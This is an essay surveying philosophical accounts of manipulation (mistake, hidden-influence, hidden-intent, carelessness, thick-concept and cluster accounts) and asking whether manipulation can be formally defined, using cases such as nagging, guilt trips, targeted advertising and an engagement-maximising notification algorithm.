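The more serious difficulty is deciding which pressure counts. A doctor who says "without this drug you'll be back in hospital within a month" also makes refusing less attractive, but he does so by giving the patient a reason. The displeased physician differs from him because of a norm about doctors, that their feelings should not affect whether a patient takes a drug. If Carola were thinking of taking a job abroad and Mark told her calmly that he would be upset, he might only be telling her something that a wife would want to know.

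### Manipulation as inducing a mistake

Noggle later proposed, in his 2025 book *Manipulation*, that trickery and pressure both work by introducing a mistake, and he defines manipulation as influence that works this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mistake in trickery is a faulty mental state. In pressure, it is an akratic choice, meaning that the target acts against her own judgement about what is best. The displeased physician's patient would be making this mistake if he took the drug because he could not face the doctor's disappointment, even though he thought that on balance he should refuse it.

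This would help anyone trying to write a formal definition, because we can identify an akratic choice by comparing what the target does with what she thinks best. At least when manipulation works by pressure, we would not have to decide what she ought to value.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, what Noggle calls the Mistake Account depends on the claim that manipulative pressure works through akrasia, and Cohen has questioned this. An invented example shows why someone might doubt it. Suppose that Tonya rates doing Y at 6 and doing X at 4. Irving nags her to do X, and putting up with the nagging would lower the value of Y to 5. If she gives in and does X, she chooses akratically, and the account implies that Irving has manipulated her. Now suppose that he nags so relentlessly that the value of Y would fall to 3. Doing X is then the sensible choice. She makes no mistake,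 so the account implies that Irving hasn't manipulated her, although he has done more of the same thing.

Noggle could reply that relentless nagging tends to give people a faulty belief by making them exaggerate how bad more of it would be. He could also say that heavy pressure becomes coercion at some point. But Tonya might judge correctly how bad more nagging would be, and a difference of one point hardly seems enough to turn pressure into coercion.

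The disagreement continues. De Marco and Davies, in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, announced that Noggle and Cohen are scheduled to reply to each other's theories in September 2026. Four other philosophers are due to comment in March 2027.

### Does the setting change what manipulation is, or when it is wrong?

The cases of the two doctors and Carola's job offer suggest that whether pressure is manipulative depends partly on the setting. If so, they support the second premise of the argument against a context-free definition, that the standard for influencing people well varies with the audience and the setting. A case supports that premise only if the setting changes whether the influence is manipulative, not just whether it is wrong.

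Whether the person being influenced is in the wrong seems to affect whether the word "manipulation" applies. Barnhill pairs Janice's holiday with a second story, in which Janice has embezzled money from her employer. Mike spends the weekend telling her that it was wrong and that she should return the money. She feels guilty and returns it. Barnhill says this isn't manipulation at all. Tonya's case is similar if Y is seriously immoral.

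However, both of Barnhill's verdicts could follow from one fixed rule, that people should feel guilty in proportion to the wrong they have done, applied to different facts about Janice. One of those facts is how wrong her act was, which makes a formal definition difficult. The guilt cases are therefore stronger evidence against defining manipulation in morally neutral terms than for a standard that shifts between audiences.

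Barnhill gives another pair of cases, in which nobody has done anything wrong. Someone selling a house bakes cookies before an open house, knowing the smell will make buyers more inclined to make an offer. A baker puts fresh cookies in an open window to attract passers-by. Barnhill thinks the seller is manipulating people and the baker isn't, because the smell of cookies is a good reason to buy cookies but not to buy a house. Here too the setting affects whether the influence is manipulative. One could again propose a single rule, that people should be moved only by what is relevant to their decision, but the rule would be exact only if someone could specify what is relevant to every decision. Noggle doubted in 1996 that any algorithm could do this, and noted that the problem had long troubled artificial intelligence researchers.

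Misdirection in games is different. A footballer who feints left and runs right wants the defender to believe something false, so on Noggle's 1996 account she manipulates him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such tricks as manipulation that isn't wrong at all, which would mean that the game affects only whether the feint is wrong, not whether it is manipulation. This is awkward for Noggle, who holds that manipulating people always counts against an action to some degree. It is compatible with Cohen's argument in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* that no wrong-making feature, such as deception or exploitation, is present in every case. One could also deny that a feint is manipulation, since defenders have agreed to play a game in which people feint. Ordinary usage doesn't clearly settle whether it is, so games are weak evidence for the premise.

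The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups drama with games, but Barnhill's discussion of films suggests that the two differ. When people disagree about whether a sad film is manipulative, she thinks they disagree about whether it makes viewers sadder than they should be, and someone may reply that excessive sadness is the ideal reaction to a sad film. Barnhill's view seems closer to how people talk, since critics call only some tearjerkers manipulative and mean it as a complaint. If drama only stopped manipulation from being wrong, every film that deliberately tried to stir our feelings would be manipulative, and the complaint would make little sense. So cinema probably has its own standard for how far a director may go, which is what the premise requires.

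Greenspan appeals to the terms of the relationship only to explain when manipulation is wrong. She describes manipulation itself as a hybrid of coercion and deception, without mentioning those terms. Noggle similarly thinks friends have an implicit agreement not to manipulate each other, which strangers lack. The agreement gives friends an extra reason not to manipulate each other, but the same act would still be manipulative between strangers.

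Baron's vice of excess can be read as a definition of manipulation or as an account of what is wrong with manipulators. It also concerns "how and when and to whom" people try to exert influence, so if it is a definition, the audience and the setting are part of the concept. But it would be a poor definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who keeps offering sound arguments to a person who has asked him to stop is also trying too hard to influence her, yet he doesn't seem to be manipulating her. The second reading may work better, in which case Baron's description doesn't support the premise.

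### A list of norms

Turning these accounts into a formal definition would require something like a* for every kind of mental state. For beliefs, that means tests of truth and relevance. For desires, it means a way to find out what the target thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions need separate standards, because sadness, anger and shame are appropriate in different circumstances, and each can be too strong or too weak. Pressure needs a rule for which burdens one person may impose on another.

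Many of these entries would also depend on the relationship. The list would need different rules for a doctor's displeasure than for a husband's, and for the smell of cookies in a bakery than in a house for sale. Using the influencer's own standard avoids having to write the list in advance, but it relies on whatever norms the influencer already accepts, even if the influencer is a sincere racist.

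Klenk argues that even a full list of norms for the target would not cover every case of manipulation. He describes a politician who wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about it. The voters believe something true for good reasons, so if the politician is manipulating them, he must be breaking a norm for influencers. Klenk thinks that a theory with so many different kinds of norm explains little, and he would replace them with a single norm about how people choose their methods of influence. A formal definition could include a long list of norms, but every new kind of relationship would require additions, and it isn't clear that the list would ever be complete.

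It would also have to be clear which entries apply. Breakey (2023) imagines Anna and Bob discussing the ethics of abortion. Anna knows some facts about fetal development that would make Bob wary of her position, but she thinks they would mislead him, so she doesn't mention them. Bob should expect this if they are opponents in a formal debate, but if they are friends trying to work out the answer together, he may well feel manipulated when he finds out. Breakey warns about settings where the participants have conflicting expectations about their roles and goals. If Anna thinks they are debating and Bob thinks they are working it out together, they would consult different entries, and even a complete list would not determine whether she had manipulated him.

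## Manipulation as hidden influence or hidden intent

When Bob learns that Anna kept facts about fetal development from him, part of his complaint may be that he didn't know she was doing it. Some philosophers think manipulation is influence that the target doesn't know about, or whose purpose the target doesn't know. If they are right, a definition might not need a list of norms, because what Bob knew and what Anna intended look like matters of fact.

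### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulating people as intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the target isn't consciously aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting the decision. Persuasion and coercion are open, since someone who hears an argument or a threat usually knows that another person is trying to change what they do. Deception is one way to hide an influence. In one example, someone who wants a partner to clean the house falsely says that their mother is coming to visit.

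*The Concept of Manipulation* (Ware 1981) gave an earlier version, which Noggle sets out as four conditions for A to have manipulated B. First, A changes B's values or choices, or B's reasons for them. Second, A restricts or "structures" B's alternatives, for example by withholding information, so that B is more likely to choose as A wishes. Third, B doesn't know or doesn't understand how A is affecting his choices. Fourth, people would normally hold a moral agent in A's position responsible for the results. The fourth condition requires a moral judgement, but someone could drop it and keep the other three.

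Alan Strudler suggested a condition that would be easier to test. It is enough for manipulation, he says in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a chain of events changes someone's behaviour "only because the person is unaware of that chain". Suppose that 10% of shoppers buy a lamp without seeing an advertisement, and 30% buy it after seeing one. When shoppers are also told why they are seeing the advertisement at that moment, only 10% buy it. The advertisement then works only on people who don't know why it appeared when it did, and a researcher could discover this without any view about how shops ought to behave.

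### Hidden intent

Other philosophers think manipulators hide their aims. Radim Belohrad, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote in 2019 that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. Iago does this by pretending to be Othello's friend.

Whitfield (2022), in *On the concept of political manipulation*, wants an account that covers many political tactics, such as a lobbying group making its leaflets look like utility bills so that people pay attention to them. He defines manipulation, in a passage Noggle quotes, as follows: A manipulates B when A tries to get B to want or do something other than what A thinks B wants or intends, using methods that "obscure and render deniable" A's intentions. Whitfield calls this account non-moralised. He expects readers to disagree about which of his cases are legitimate, but thinks they can still agree on what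 the cases have in common.

These accounts look easier to formalise than the earlier ones, which needed a standard for good reasoning or for how angry Jones should be. Psychologists already study what people notice, and researchers have proposed mathematical definitions of intent for software. The hidden-influence account also sharply distinguishes manipulation from coercion. Klenk considered this its main theoretical attraction in 2021, although he rejects the account.

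### Manipulation in the open

A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose. The same is true of adolescents who pressure a friend to smoke, and of many guilt trips. Nagging works only if the parent notices it, so it is close to the opposite of what Strudler described.

Susser and colleagues reply that people who use guilt or temptation openly have usually tried to hide what they were doing and failed. They argue that once we know someone is trying to influence us, we can take that into account like anything else. Mike may have tried to hide his influence and failed, if he hoped Janice would hear only worry in his remarks about her holiday, but the teenager has nothing to gain from secrecy.

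An influence can also work on someone who knows about it. In one of Klenk's examples, Zaire works in online marketing and knows why she keeps seeing advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She had no plans to have children and tries to ignore the advertisements, but she begins to doubt her decision. Klenk also borrows a case from Gorin, in which a recovering alcoholic is competing with a colleague for a promotion. The colleague drinks in front of her, offers her drinks, describes the pleasures of drinking and doesn't hide why. After a stressful event she relapses, and he gets the job. Gorin's case is harder to dismiss, because someone might say that the advertisements only reminded Zaire of a question she hadn't settled.

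Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence account makes manipulation depend on how perceptive the target is. If a car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it, the account implies that the salesman hasn't manipulated him. This objection seems weaker than the examples, because Susser and colleagues describe "attempted covertness" as central, and say only that manipulators don't succeed unless the target is unaware. They can therefore say that the salesman tried to manipulate the buyer and failed, just as a liar can fail to deceive.

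However, the distinction between attempt and success matters for a proof. Whether a system succeeds in hiding its influence depends on who is using it, so proving that it never succeeds would require information about its users. Proving that it never tries would instead require an account of what the system is trying to do.

One could also exclude these cases and treat nagging as a kind of pressure, which needs its own condition. A definition restricted to hidden influence would then cover only part of what people call manipulation.

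### Plausible deniability

Accounts based on hidden intent have the same trouble with nagging and with some famous political cases. In 1964 an advertisement against Barry Goldwater showed a small girl counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion. Noggle points out that people often cite it as manipulation, yet everyone could see that it was meant to turn voters against Goldwater. He adds that politicians who redraw electoral districts to favour their own party usually hide their purpose, but so do car thieves, and secrecy is not part of the definition of car theft.

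According to Noggle, Whitfield sometimes falls back on a weaker claim, that manipulators need only be able to deny their intentions plausibly. This accounts for some guilt trips, since Janice may know what her father is doing, but he can always say that he was only telling her how he felt. It doesn't account for the teenager, who would readily admit to wanting the phone.

Noggle asks who must find the denial plausible, and how plausible it must be. Janice wouldn't believe Mike's denial, but a neighbour might. We also need to know which intention the person is denying. The people who made the 1964 advertisement couldn't deny wanting to cost Goldwater votes, though they might have denied wanting to terrify anyone.

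Whitfield could answer by specifying an audience and a threshold, for instance that a denial is plausible if at least a quarter of voters would believe it. That would be exact, but voters may be more willing to believe their own party than its opponents. The same denial could then be plausible in one district but not in another, so the definition would have to specify which voters count.

### Easily aware of what?

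The phrase "couldn't easily become aware" raises similar questions. Susser and colleagues imagine a psychiatrist whose advertisements appear only to people who seem depressed, and only at the times of day when they are likely to feel worst. They think their account gives grounds for condemning this as manipulative. But the people who see the advertisement may know that it is an advertisement and that the psychiatrist wants patients. They don't know why it has appeared now. Advertisements that imitate posts by ordinary users instead hide the fact that anyone is advertising.

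If an influence counted as open only when the target understood exactly how it worked, all influence would be hidden, because nobody fully knows how an argument changes their mind. If the target only had to know that someone was trying to influence them, the psychiatrist's advertisement would count as open. Susser and colleagues need a requirement between these two. Perhaps the target must be able to find out the facts about the influence that are relevant to the decision. But to say which facts are relevant, we need a standard for deciding well, and awareness was supposed to replace that standard.

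Manipulation sometimes relies on people not knowing what others know. Klenk takes an example from the philosophers Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville, in which Japanese propagandists in the Second World War promise to treat African American defectors well. The African American soldiers know that the promise is a trick to create distrust. The white soldiers can't be sure that the African American soldiers know this, so distrust spreads and the army withdraws the African American units. Klenk counts this as open manipulation because the Americans are aware of the scheme. One could also call it hidden, because it relies on the white soldiers' ignorance of what the African American soldiers know.

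It is also unclear who must find it easy to become aware of the influence, and how much effort still counts as easy. Zaire recognises targeted advertising at once, while someone who has never heard of it might not work it out in a week. The political theorist Andrew Sabl, whom Noggle discusses, describes politicians who release enormous amounts of information about procedure and then offer a slanted account of what it means. Voters could in principle read all of it, but Sabl thinks it often isn't rational for them to acquire the expertise they would need.

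A formal definition could handle all this with parameters. Let F be the fact that someone would have to discover, G a group of people, and t the time they spend trying. If s(F, G, t) is the share of the group who succeed, we could count an influence as hidden when

s(F, G, t) < q

where q is a threshold. Suppose that after ten minutes, 95% of a site's users can tell that the psychiatrist's message is an advertisement, but only 4% can tell that the site timed it to their mood. With q at 50%, the influence is open if F is the fact that it is an advertisement and hidden if F is the timing. If G were made up of marketers like Zaire, perhaps 70% would work out the timing, and the influence would be open in both respects.

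A researcher can measure s, but no measurement shows that t should be ten minutes. If t were longer, more people would discover the influence and it would be more likely to count as open, so the definition would make targets more responsible for protecting themselves. Klenk worries that the hidden-influence account encourages governments to educate the public when they should be restraining manipulators. Susser and colleagues allow that manipulation may be a matter of degree, in which case we could report s and do without q, but we would still have to choose F, G and t.

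### What a manipulator has to intend

Philosophers differ widely on what state of mind an influencer must have to count as manipulating someone. Iago meets even the strictest requirement, because he intends to lead Othello astray. Marcia Baron thinks that requiring such an intention is too strict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that people can manipulate someone merely by aiming to get their way and being reckless about how they do it, even if they are unaware of having this aim.

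Kate Manne describes Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives she thinks give her too little attention. The gifts make them feel guilty. Joan doesn't consciously intend this, but Manne's description makes it plausible that she is manipulating them. Someone who thinks manipulation requires a conscious intention can deny that she is, but a definition with that requirement would also exclude young children, who sometimes behave in ways we would naturally call manipulative.

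If Joan is a manipulator, we can't find out simply by asking her what she intends. We might learn more by watching what she does when a relative thanks her warmly, feels no guilt and still doesn't call. If she then stops giving gifts, that is some evidence that she meant them to cause guilt, although she may just have become discouraged.

On Klenk's account, people act manipulatively if they aim to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregard whether that method reveals to the target any reasons there may be for doing so. Klenk would replace a long list with this single norm. It doesn't require any intention to mislead. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) compares it to Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, in which liars try to say something false, whereas bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true.

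Carelessness of this kind explains why the teenager's nagging and Zaire's advertisements are manipulative even though nobody hides them. It also covers many other cases, since parents of small children often use whatever works, and sellers seldom choose a sales method because it shows buyers what reasons they have. Klenk accepts that these are manipulation and says that manipulation is often permissible.

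Klenk wrote in 2021 that his account identifies manipulation without moralising, but a year later he called the manipulator's fault negligence and said that manipulators violate a norm. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because failing to consider something is negligent only if one should have considered it. Someone who writes an email without thinking about the weather hasn't neglected the weather. If "disregards" in Klenk's definition means only that the target's reasons played no part in the choice of method, it describes a fact about the influencer. If it means that those reasons should have played a part, the definition includes a standard for influencing people well, which is the first premise of the argument against a context-free definition.

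### An algorithm that keeps whatever works

Some influences have no obvious author. Suppose a company writes a program that shows its users different pages and notifications, measures how long they stay, and keeps using whatever makes them stay longest. After thousands of rounds, the program ends up telling a user that her friends miss her, late at night when she is alone. Many people would call this manipulation if an employee had chosen it, but nobody at the company chose it or knows about it.

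Nobody intended to lead the user astray. The company may be open about its intention to keep people on the site. The influence is probably hidden from her, but it isn't clear that anyone is exerting it intentionally, as Susser and colleagues require. Baron's description could fit the company if it knew that the program might find methods like this and ran it anyway.

One of several possible responses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that manipulation doesn't require any state of mind. Klenk distinguishes being manipulated from manipulating, and defends something like this view of being manipulated. He argues that Othello's beliefs would be just as manipulated if Iago were an android, but not if Othello had come to suspect Desdemona because of a bad dream. The android may have no intentions, so we can't use intentions to distinguish the two cases. Klenk instead defines manipulated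 behaviour as behaviour that an injustice explains. This makes the android's intentions irrelevant, but it also makes the definition depend on what is unjust.

Another response is that the program isn't manipulating anyone, because it has no intentions. This is consistent, and we could still object to the notifications on other grounds. But then a company could avoid the charge of manipulation by letting a program find tactics that its employees would be ashamed to choose.

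Others prefer to use the word more broadly. According to Jongepier and Klenk's summary in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jessica Pepp and her co-authors suggest that we might speak as if machines could manipulate us, even if they don't literally do so, and ask what purpose we want the concept to serve. Sven Nyholm calls such influences "manipulation-like". Either proposal would let a formal definition include the program, but someone would have to decide which resemblances to human manipulation matter, and that may depend on the definition's purpose.

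The remaining response is to look for carelessness in the program or its designers. Klenk proposes asking whether the designers of Headspace, a meditation app, would have chosen its "Mindful Moments" notifications even if these had not revealed any reasons for being mindful. He writes that the notifications are manipulative if the answer is "no", but his own definition implies that they are manipulative if the answer is "yes".

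Finding the right designer may be difficult. Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt, whose chapter Jongepier and Klenk summarise, argue that manipulation by systems that maximise engagement is emergent. They compare it to collective action and don't think we can trace it to any individual's intentions. We could avoid this problem by asking about the program's selection rule instead of anyone's state of mind.

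### How much care is enough

We could prove that the selection rule in the example is careless in one sense. Its only input is engagement, so if two notifications hold users equally long, the rule ranks them equally, whether or not either notification reveals any reasons. We would need no information about the users to prove this.

Proving that a program takes care is harder. Suppose that we give each notification v a score R(v) for how well it reveals the user's reasons, and let E(v) be the minutes for which it holds her. The program could then choose the notification with the highest value of

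E(v) + λR(v)

where λ (lambda) is the weight that it gives to revealing reasons. If λ is zero, we have the original program. Suppose that one notification holds users for 30 minutes and has an R of 2, while another holds them for 34 minutes and has an R of 0. The program prefers the first only if λ is greater than 2. At a λ of 0.01 it no longer disregards reasons completely, but it would still choose the second notification, and few people would be reassured.

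So a definition based on carelessness has to say how large λ must be and how to calculate R. Calculating R means deciding what reasons a user has and whether a notification reveals them. "Your friends miss you" may reveal a good reason to log in if it is true and she has been meaning to write to them, but it probably doesn't if it is false or she needs to sleep. Knowing exactly what she notices and what the company intends wouldn't determine which reasons she has or whether the notification reveals them.

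The same question arises about the company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a program might count as manipulative because its designers didn't take "sufficient care" to prevent it from manipulating people. We could record how many notifications they reviewed and what they did about complaints, but we couldn't tell from those records how much care was sufficient. Reviewing one notification in a hundred might be enough for a shop that sells lamps but far too little for a site used by depressed teenagers. If so, we can't judge whether a company took sufficient care without knowing who its users are.

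## Whether the concept of manipulation can be separated from its evaluation

Every account so far has relied on a standard, whether for reasoning well, for how angry Jones should be, or for how much care a company should take. Philosophers may not have found the right neutral description yet, or there may not be one, because calling an influence manipulative is partly a way of criticising it. If manipulation is a thick concept, meaning one that both describes and evaluates, someone who wants a formal definition has to find out whether the description can be separated from the criticism.

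### Is the criticism part of the concept?

The simplest evidence that manipulation is a thick concept is how people use the word. If Tonya tells a friend that Irving manipulated her, the friend will hear a complaint. "He manipulated me, and I don't mind at all" would need explaining. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a morally neutral definition would therefore leave out part of what people typically mean in conversation.

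Felicia Ackerman's 1995 list of features connected with manipulation also suggests that the concept is hard to separate from its evaluation. The list includes deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, inhibiting rational deliberation, playing on non-rational impulses and unethicalness itself. Jongepier and Klenk explain that several features people associate with manipulation, such as deceiving others or using them for one's own benefit, look immoral unless something excuses them. So someone who understands what manipulation is may thereby understand that it is bad.

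This evidence isn't conclusive, because a word can describe something that almost everybody dislikes without the dislike being part of its meaning. Nearly everyone deplores famines, for example, but a demographer can define a famine by food supplies and death rates, and someone who didn't care whether anyone starved could apply that definition correctly. Ackerman also says that no feature on her list is necessary, so an influence could be manipulative without being unethical.

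On the other side, people often use the word without criticism, as when they say that pilots manipulate controls or orthopaedists manipulate fractures. A defender of thickness can reply that "manipulation" expresses a different concept when the target is a person's mind. Allen Wood gives an example that is harder to set aside, in which a politician at a rally silences a heckler by skilful manipulation instead of having security guards remove him. The target is a person and the word has its ordinary sense, yet we might well applaud the politician.

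However, as with the interrogator, an influence can be bad in one respect and still be justified on balance. The politician's manipulation might count against what she did but matter less than avoiding force. We can check by supposing that she could have quietened the heckler just as well by answering his question. If that would have been better, there was something bad about manipulating him, and she chose the lesser evil.

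This check gives less support to thickness in other cases. Jongepier and Klenk suggest that artists who manipulate their audiences may not be doing anything even pro tanto wrong. In an example from Cohen, Michael advises Rachel to stop looking for a job and take a master's degree, which is excellent advice that he plans to follow himself. But Rachel compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he hides his enthusiasm and gives the advice in a flat voice. Cohen counts this as manipulation, although Michael has no ulterior motive. It might have been slightly better if he could have persuaded her while being frank, but that intuition is faint and may only reflect a general preference for frankness.

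Cohen goes further and argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, since people constantly use it to smooth over awkwardness and calm each other's insecurities. His book opens with someone who, on an ordinary morning, sets the alarm clock ten minutes fast, tells a small daughter that dressing quickly will prove she is grown up, and gives a grouchy landlord a big smile. If such everyday acts all count as manipulation, then most manipulation is harmless.

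But that depends on how we classify the harmless cases. Later in the same chapter, Cohen says that smiling at a clerk to get better service is normally not manipulative, and it is hard to see how that case differs from the landlord case. Someone who thinks the concept is thick could say that neither smile is manipulation because neither is wrong. People are likely to classify these cases in whatever way suits their theory, so the cases can't settle the dispute.

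Wood also argues from how people explain why things are wrong. If someone asks what is wrong with social media, "it's manipulative" seems like an informative answer. In Jongepier and Klenk's version of the argument, the answer would lose some of its force if the concept of manipulation already included badness. It would be a little like saying that social media is a bad influence because it influences people badly.

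Wood's argument works well against a definition such as "wrongful influence", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that fully moralised definitions of that kind were Wood's target. It works less well against the claim that manipulation is a thick concept. Cruelty is a standard example of a thick concept, yet "It was wrong because it was cruel" is a good explanation. It is informative because it identifies the kind of wrong. If Wood's argument showed that manipulation isn't thick, it would show the same about cruelty.

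Even if criticism is part of the concept of manipulation, a formal definition could still use a neutral description that covers the same influences, if one exists, and leave readers to add the criticism.

### Shapelessness

The third premise draws on McDowell's argument that evaluative concepts may have no neutral description. He accepted that two things can't differ in value unless they also differ in some neutral respect. So if two influences involve the same words, relationship, thoughts and results, either both are manipulative or neither is. But it doesn't follow that all manipulative influences have something in common that we could state in neutral terms. On his view, we might need the concept of manipulation itself to see why they belong together, however many we listed.

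In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen quotes several examples meant to make this plausible. Margaret Little observes that kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, while the pain of a spinal tap is different. She thinks we can explain why only by using the concept of cruelty. Simon Kirchin describes a small child who badly wants some chocolate. Refusing to share it might be cruel, but it could be kind if we are worried about her teeth. If someone has just hurt her feelings, sharing it might be kinder after all. Kirchin thinks such variations could continue indefinitely.

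Manipulation seems to work this way too. Offering people bad reasons is a classic manipulative tactic, but it isn't always manipulative. Cohen imagines two people on a date who realise they aren't a match and fill the silence by explaining abstract ideas to each other with careless arguments. Each goes home with new beliefs that rest on bad reasons, but neither has manipulated the other. Teachers also give beginners explanations they know to be inaccurate, and we don't normally call this manipulation, though we might if a teacher simplified a rival's theory to make it look silly.

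If manipulation is shapeless, anyone who tries to define it without evaluative words is in much the same position as McDowell's outsider. Even with neutral descriptions of a thousand attempts at influence and our verdict on each, they couldn't reliably sort the next thousand.

Väyrynen distinguishes two readings of the claim of shapelessness. It could mean only that no neutral pattern is part of what the word means or, more strongly, that no neutral pattern unites the cases at all, not even one that we might discover by investigating them. People used the word "water" competently for centuries, for example, before chemists discovered that all water is made of hydrogen and oxygen. A formal definition of manipulation could rely on a similar discovery, so only the stronger claim would rule out such a definition.

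Nobody has established that evaluative concepts are shapeless. According to Väyrynen, McDowell was only trying to remove a prejudice against shapelessness, and the boldest conclusion anyone explicitly defends is Kirchin's, that these concepts are shapeless for all we know. Väyrynen replies that, for all we know, they are not shapeless.

### Learning a concept from examples

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued against shapelessness in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). People learn a concept from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases. Tonya may have learned what "manipulative" means from a few dozen incidents, but she can recognise manipulation in a novel about people unlike anyone she knows. If the incidents had nothing in common, it is hard to see how she could have learned to do this from them.

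They also describe how neutral information changes a moral judgement. We hear that someone broke a promise and think the action was wrong. We then learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and decide it was right. When we find out that many more people died as a result, we go back to our original view. This looks like an orderly response to facts about promises and deaths, but it also looks a lot like Kirchin's story about the chocolate, where every new fact can reverse the verdict and the new facts may never run out.

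Philosophers who accept shapelessness are often moral particularists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* says that, on their view, sound moral judgement doesn't depend on a suitable supply of principles, which are at best crutches. They can reply that Tonya did learn a pattern, but an evaluative one. She learned to notice when one person is treating another badly in a certain way, and she can recognise this in new cases. Each of her verdicts depends on the neutral facts of the case, but those facts need not be similar across cases. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, gives a limited defence of this position, claiming that Jackson, Pettit and Smith have no compelling argument that shapelessness is false.

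The reply does not make clear how Tonya detects the evaluative pattern, since she sees and hears only words, faces and events. Some process in her brain turns these into a judgment, and a complete description of that process would be a neutral rule for predicting what she will call manipulative.

But the rule would also predict her mistakes, and a definition should pick out the influences that really are manipulative. The rule would also be far too long. If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, a pattern exists, but it could be as complicated as a brain, which would make it unusable in a proof.

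Väyrynen doubts that evaluation has much to do with our failure to say what manipulative influences have in common without using the concept of manipulation. Philosophers have had notorious trouble defining "horse" and "red" in independent terms, and we can't say which experiences are painful without relying on the concept of pain, yet none of these concepts is evaluative. Our failure with manipulation may just reflect how most ordinary concepts work.

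Väyrynen also thinks that shapelessness is no reason to believe that thick words are evaluative in meaning. In other work he has argued that the evaluation usually comes from what people take for granted in a conversation. Tonya's friend hears a complaint because both assume that people dislike such treatment. The politician's admirers don't assume this about the heckler, so they can use the same word as praise.

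If this is right, it removes one of the main reasons for the premise that no neutral description captures the concept. A formal definition would be no easier to write, however, because concepts that involve no moral judgement can also be hard to define formally. For example, nobody can prove that a photo-sorting program never overlooks a horse, because nobody can state exactly which arrangements of pixels show one.

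### Description plus a thin evaluation

In 2009, Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka proposed a way to separate the description in a thick concept from the evaluation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* divides accounts of how these concepts combine the two into reductive and non-reductive ones, and Elstein and Hurka's is reductive. On their analysis, when we call a distribution of goods just, we mean roughly that it is good because of certain properties that have to do with how people's shares compare. We don't have to say which properties these are, because the description specifies only their general kind. The rest of the meaning comes from the thin concept *good*.

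Someone could adapt this to manipulation. An influence would be manipulative if it is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, and the way it affects the target's decision makes it bad to some extent. Let B be the set of ways of affecting a decision that make an influence bad. Suppose one person thinks B contains only "creating a false belief" and "exaggerating a danger". Spreading a false rumour is then manipulation, and wearing a smart suit to an interview isn't, provided the suit misleads nobody. A stricter person might add "winning favour by one's appearance", and the suit would then count. These two people would share a concept of manipulation but disagree about what belongs in B.

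Roberts defends the opposing view that thick concepts are irreducibly thick. But even if Elstein and Hurka are right, their analysis doesn't produce a neutral definition, because we need to know what is bad before we can sort the cases. It does let us put all the evaluation in one place, as with the number a* for how angry Jones should be. If the list B were short and we could describe each entry neutrally, the completed definition would be fully formal, but if McDowell is right, no such list would ever be complete.

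The adapted analysis also makes manipulation at least somewhat bad by definition. It implies that if there was nothing bad about Michael's flat voice, he wasn't manipulating Rachel, and Cohen would be wrong about that case.

### Resemblance to clear cases

Ackerman thought that no definition of manipulation would work, neutral or otherwise. She thought the term had what William Alston called combinatorial vagueness, meaning that several conditions affect whether a word applies, but nobody can sharply separate the combinations that are enough from those that aren't. Deception plus pressure might be enough in one case, and shrewdness plus an appeal to vanity in another. For some combinations, even competent speakers couldn't say whether the word applies.

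In *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, Cohen (2025) treats manipulation as a cluster concept. An influence counts as manipulation if it resembles the clear cases in enough features, none of which is necessary. A metaphor holds the cluster together. When we see an influence as manipulation, we see one person operating another like a machine, which Cohen calls "mechanification". He says that we identify manipulation by perception, and that a gradually changing influence passes a threshold at which we start to see it as manipulation.

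Cohen wants the concept of manipulation to be purely descriptive. The metaphor of operating a person like a machine does not have to imply criticism, although "you treated me like a machine" usually does. Someone who sets his own alarm clock ten minutes fast operates himself in much the same way without objecting to it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Cohen's account as six features. The table scores three influences on each, from 0 (absent) to 3 (strongly present). All the numbers are invented, and Cohen doesn't propose a score.

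| Feature | Nagging | Gaslighting | Interview suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to operate the target like a mechanism | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Getting into the target's head | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Exploiting psychological vulnerabilities | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Lack of transparency | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Unwanted effects on the target | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Departure from what we expect in the situation | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Total out of 18 | 9 | 18 | 4 |

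To turn the table into a definition, we could give each feature a weight and say that an influence is manipulative if

(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆) / 3(w₁ + w₂ + … + w₆) ≥ c

The x's are the scores in the table, the w's are the weights, and c is the cut-off. The left-hand side is the influence's total score as a share of the highest possible total. With equal weights, this share is 100% for gaslighting, 50% for nagging and 22% for the suit.

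If we set the cut-off c at 50%, nagging only just counts as manipulation. Someone who thinks manipulation is essentially hidden might double the weight on lack of transparency, which would lower nagging's score to 43%, so it would no longer count. Someone who cares more about how targets are affected might double the weight on unwanted effects, which would raise the score to 57%. The arithmetic is exact each time, but it gives no reason to prefer one set of weights over another. Gaslighting counts as manipulation whatever the weights and the cut-off, because it has the highest score on every feature.

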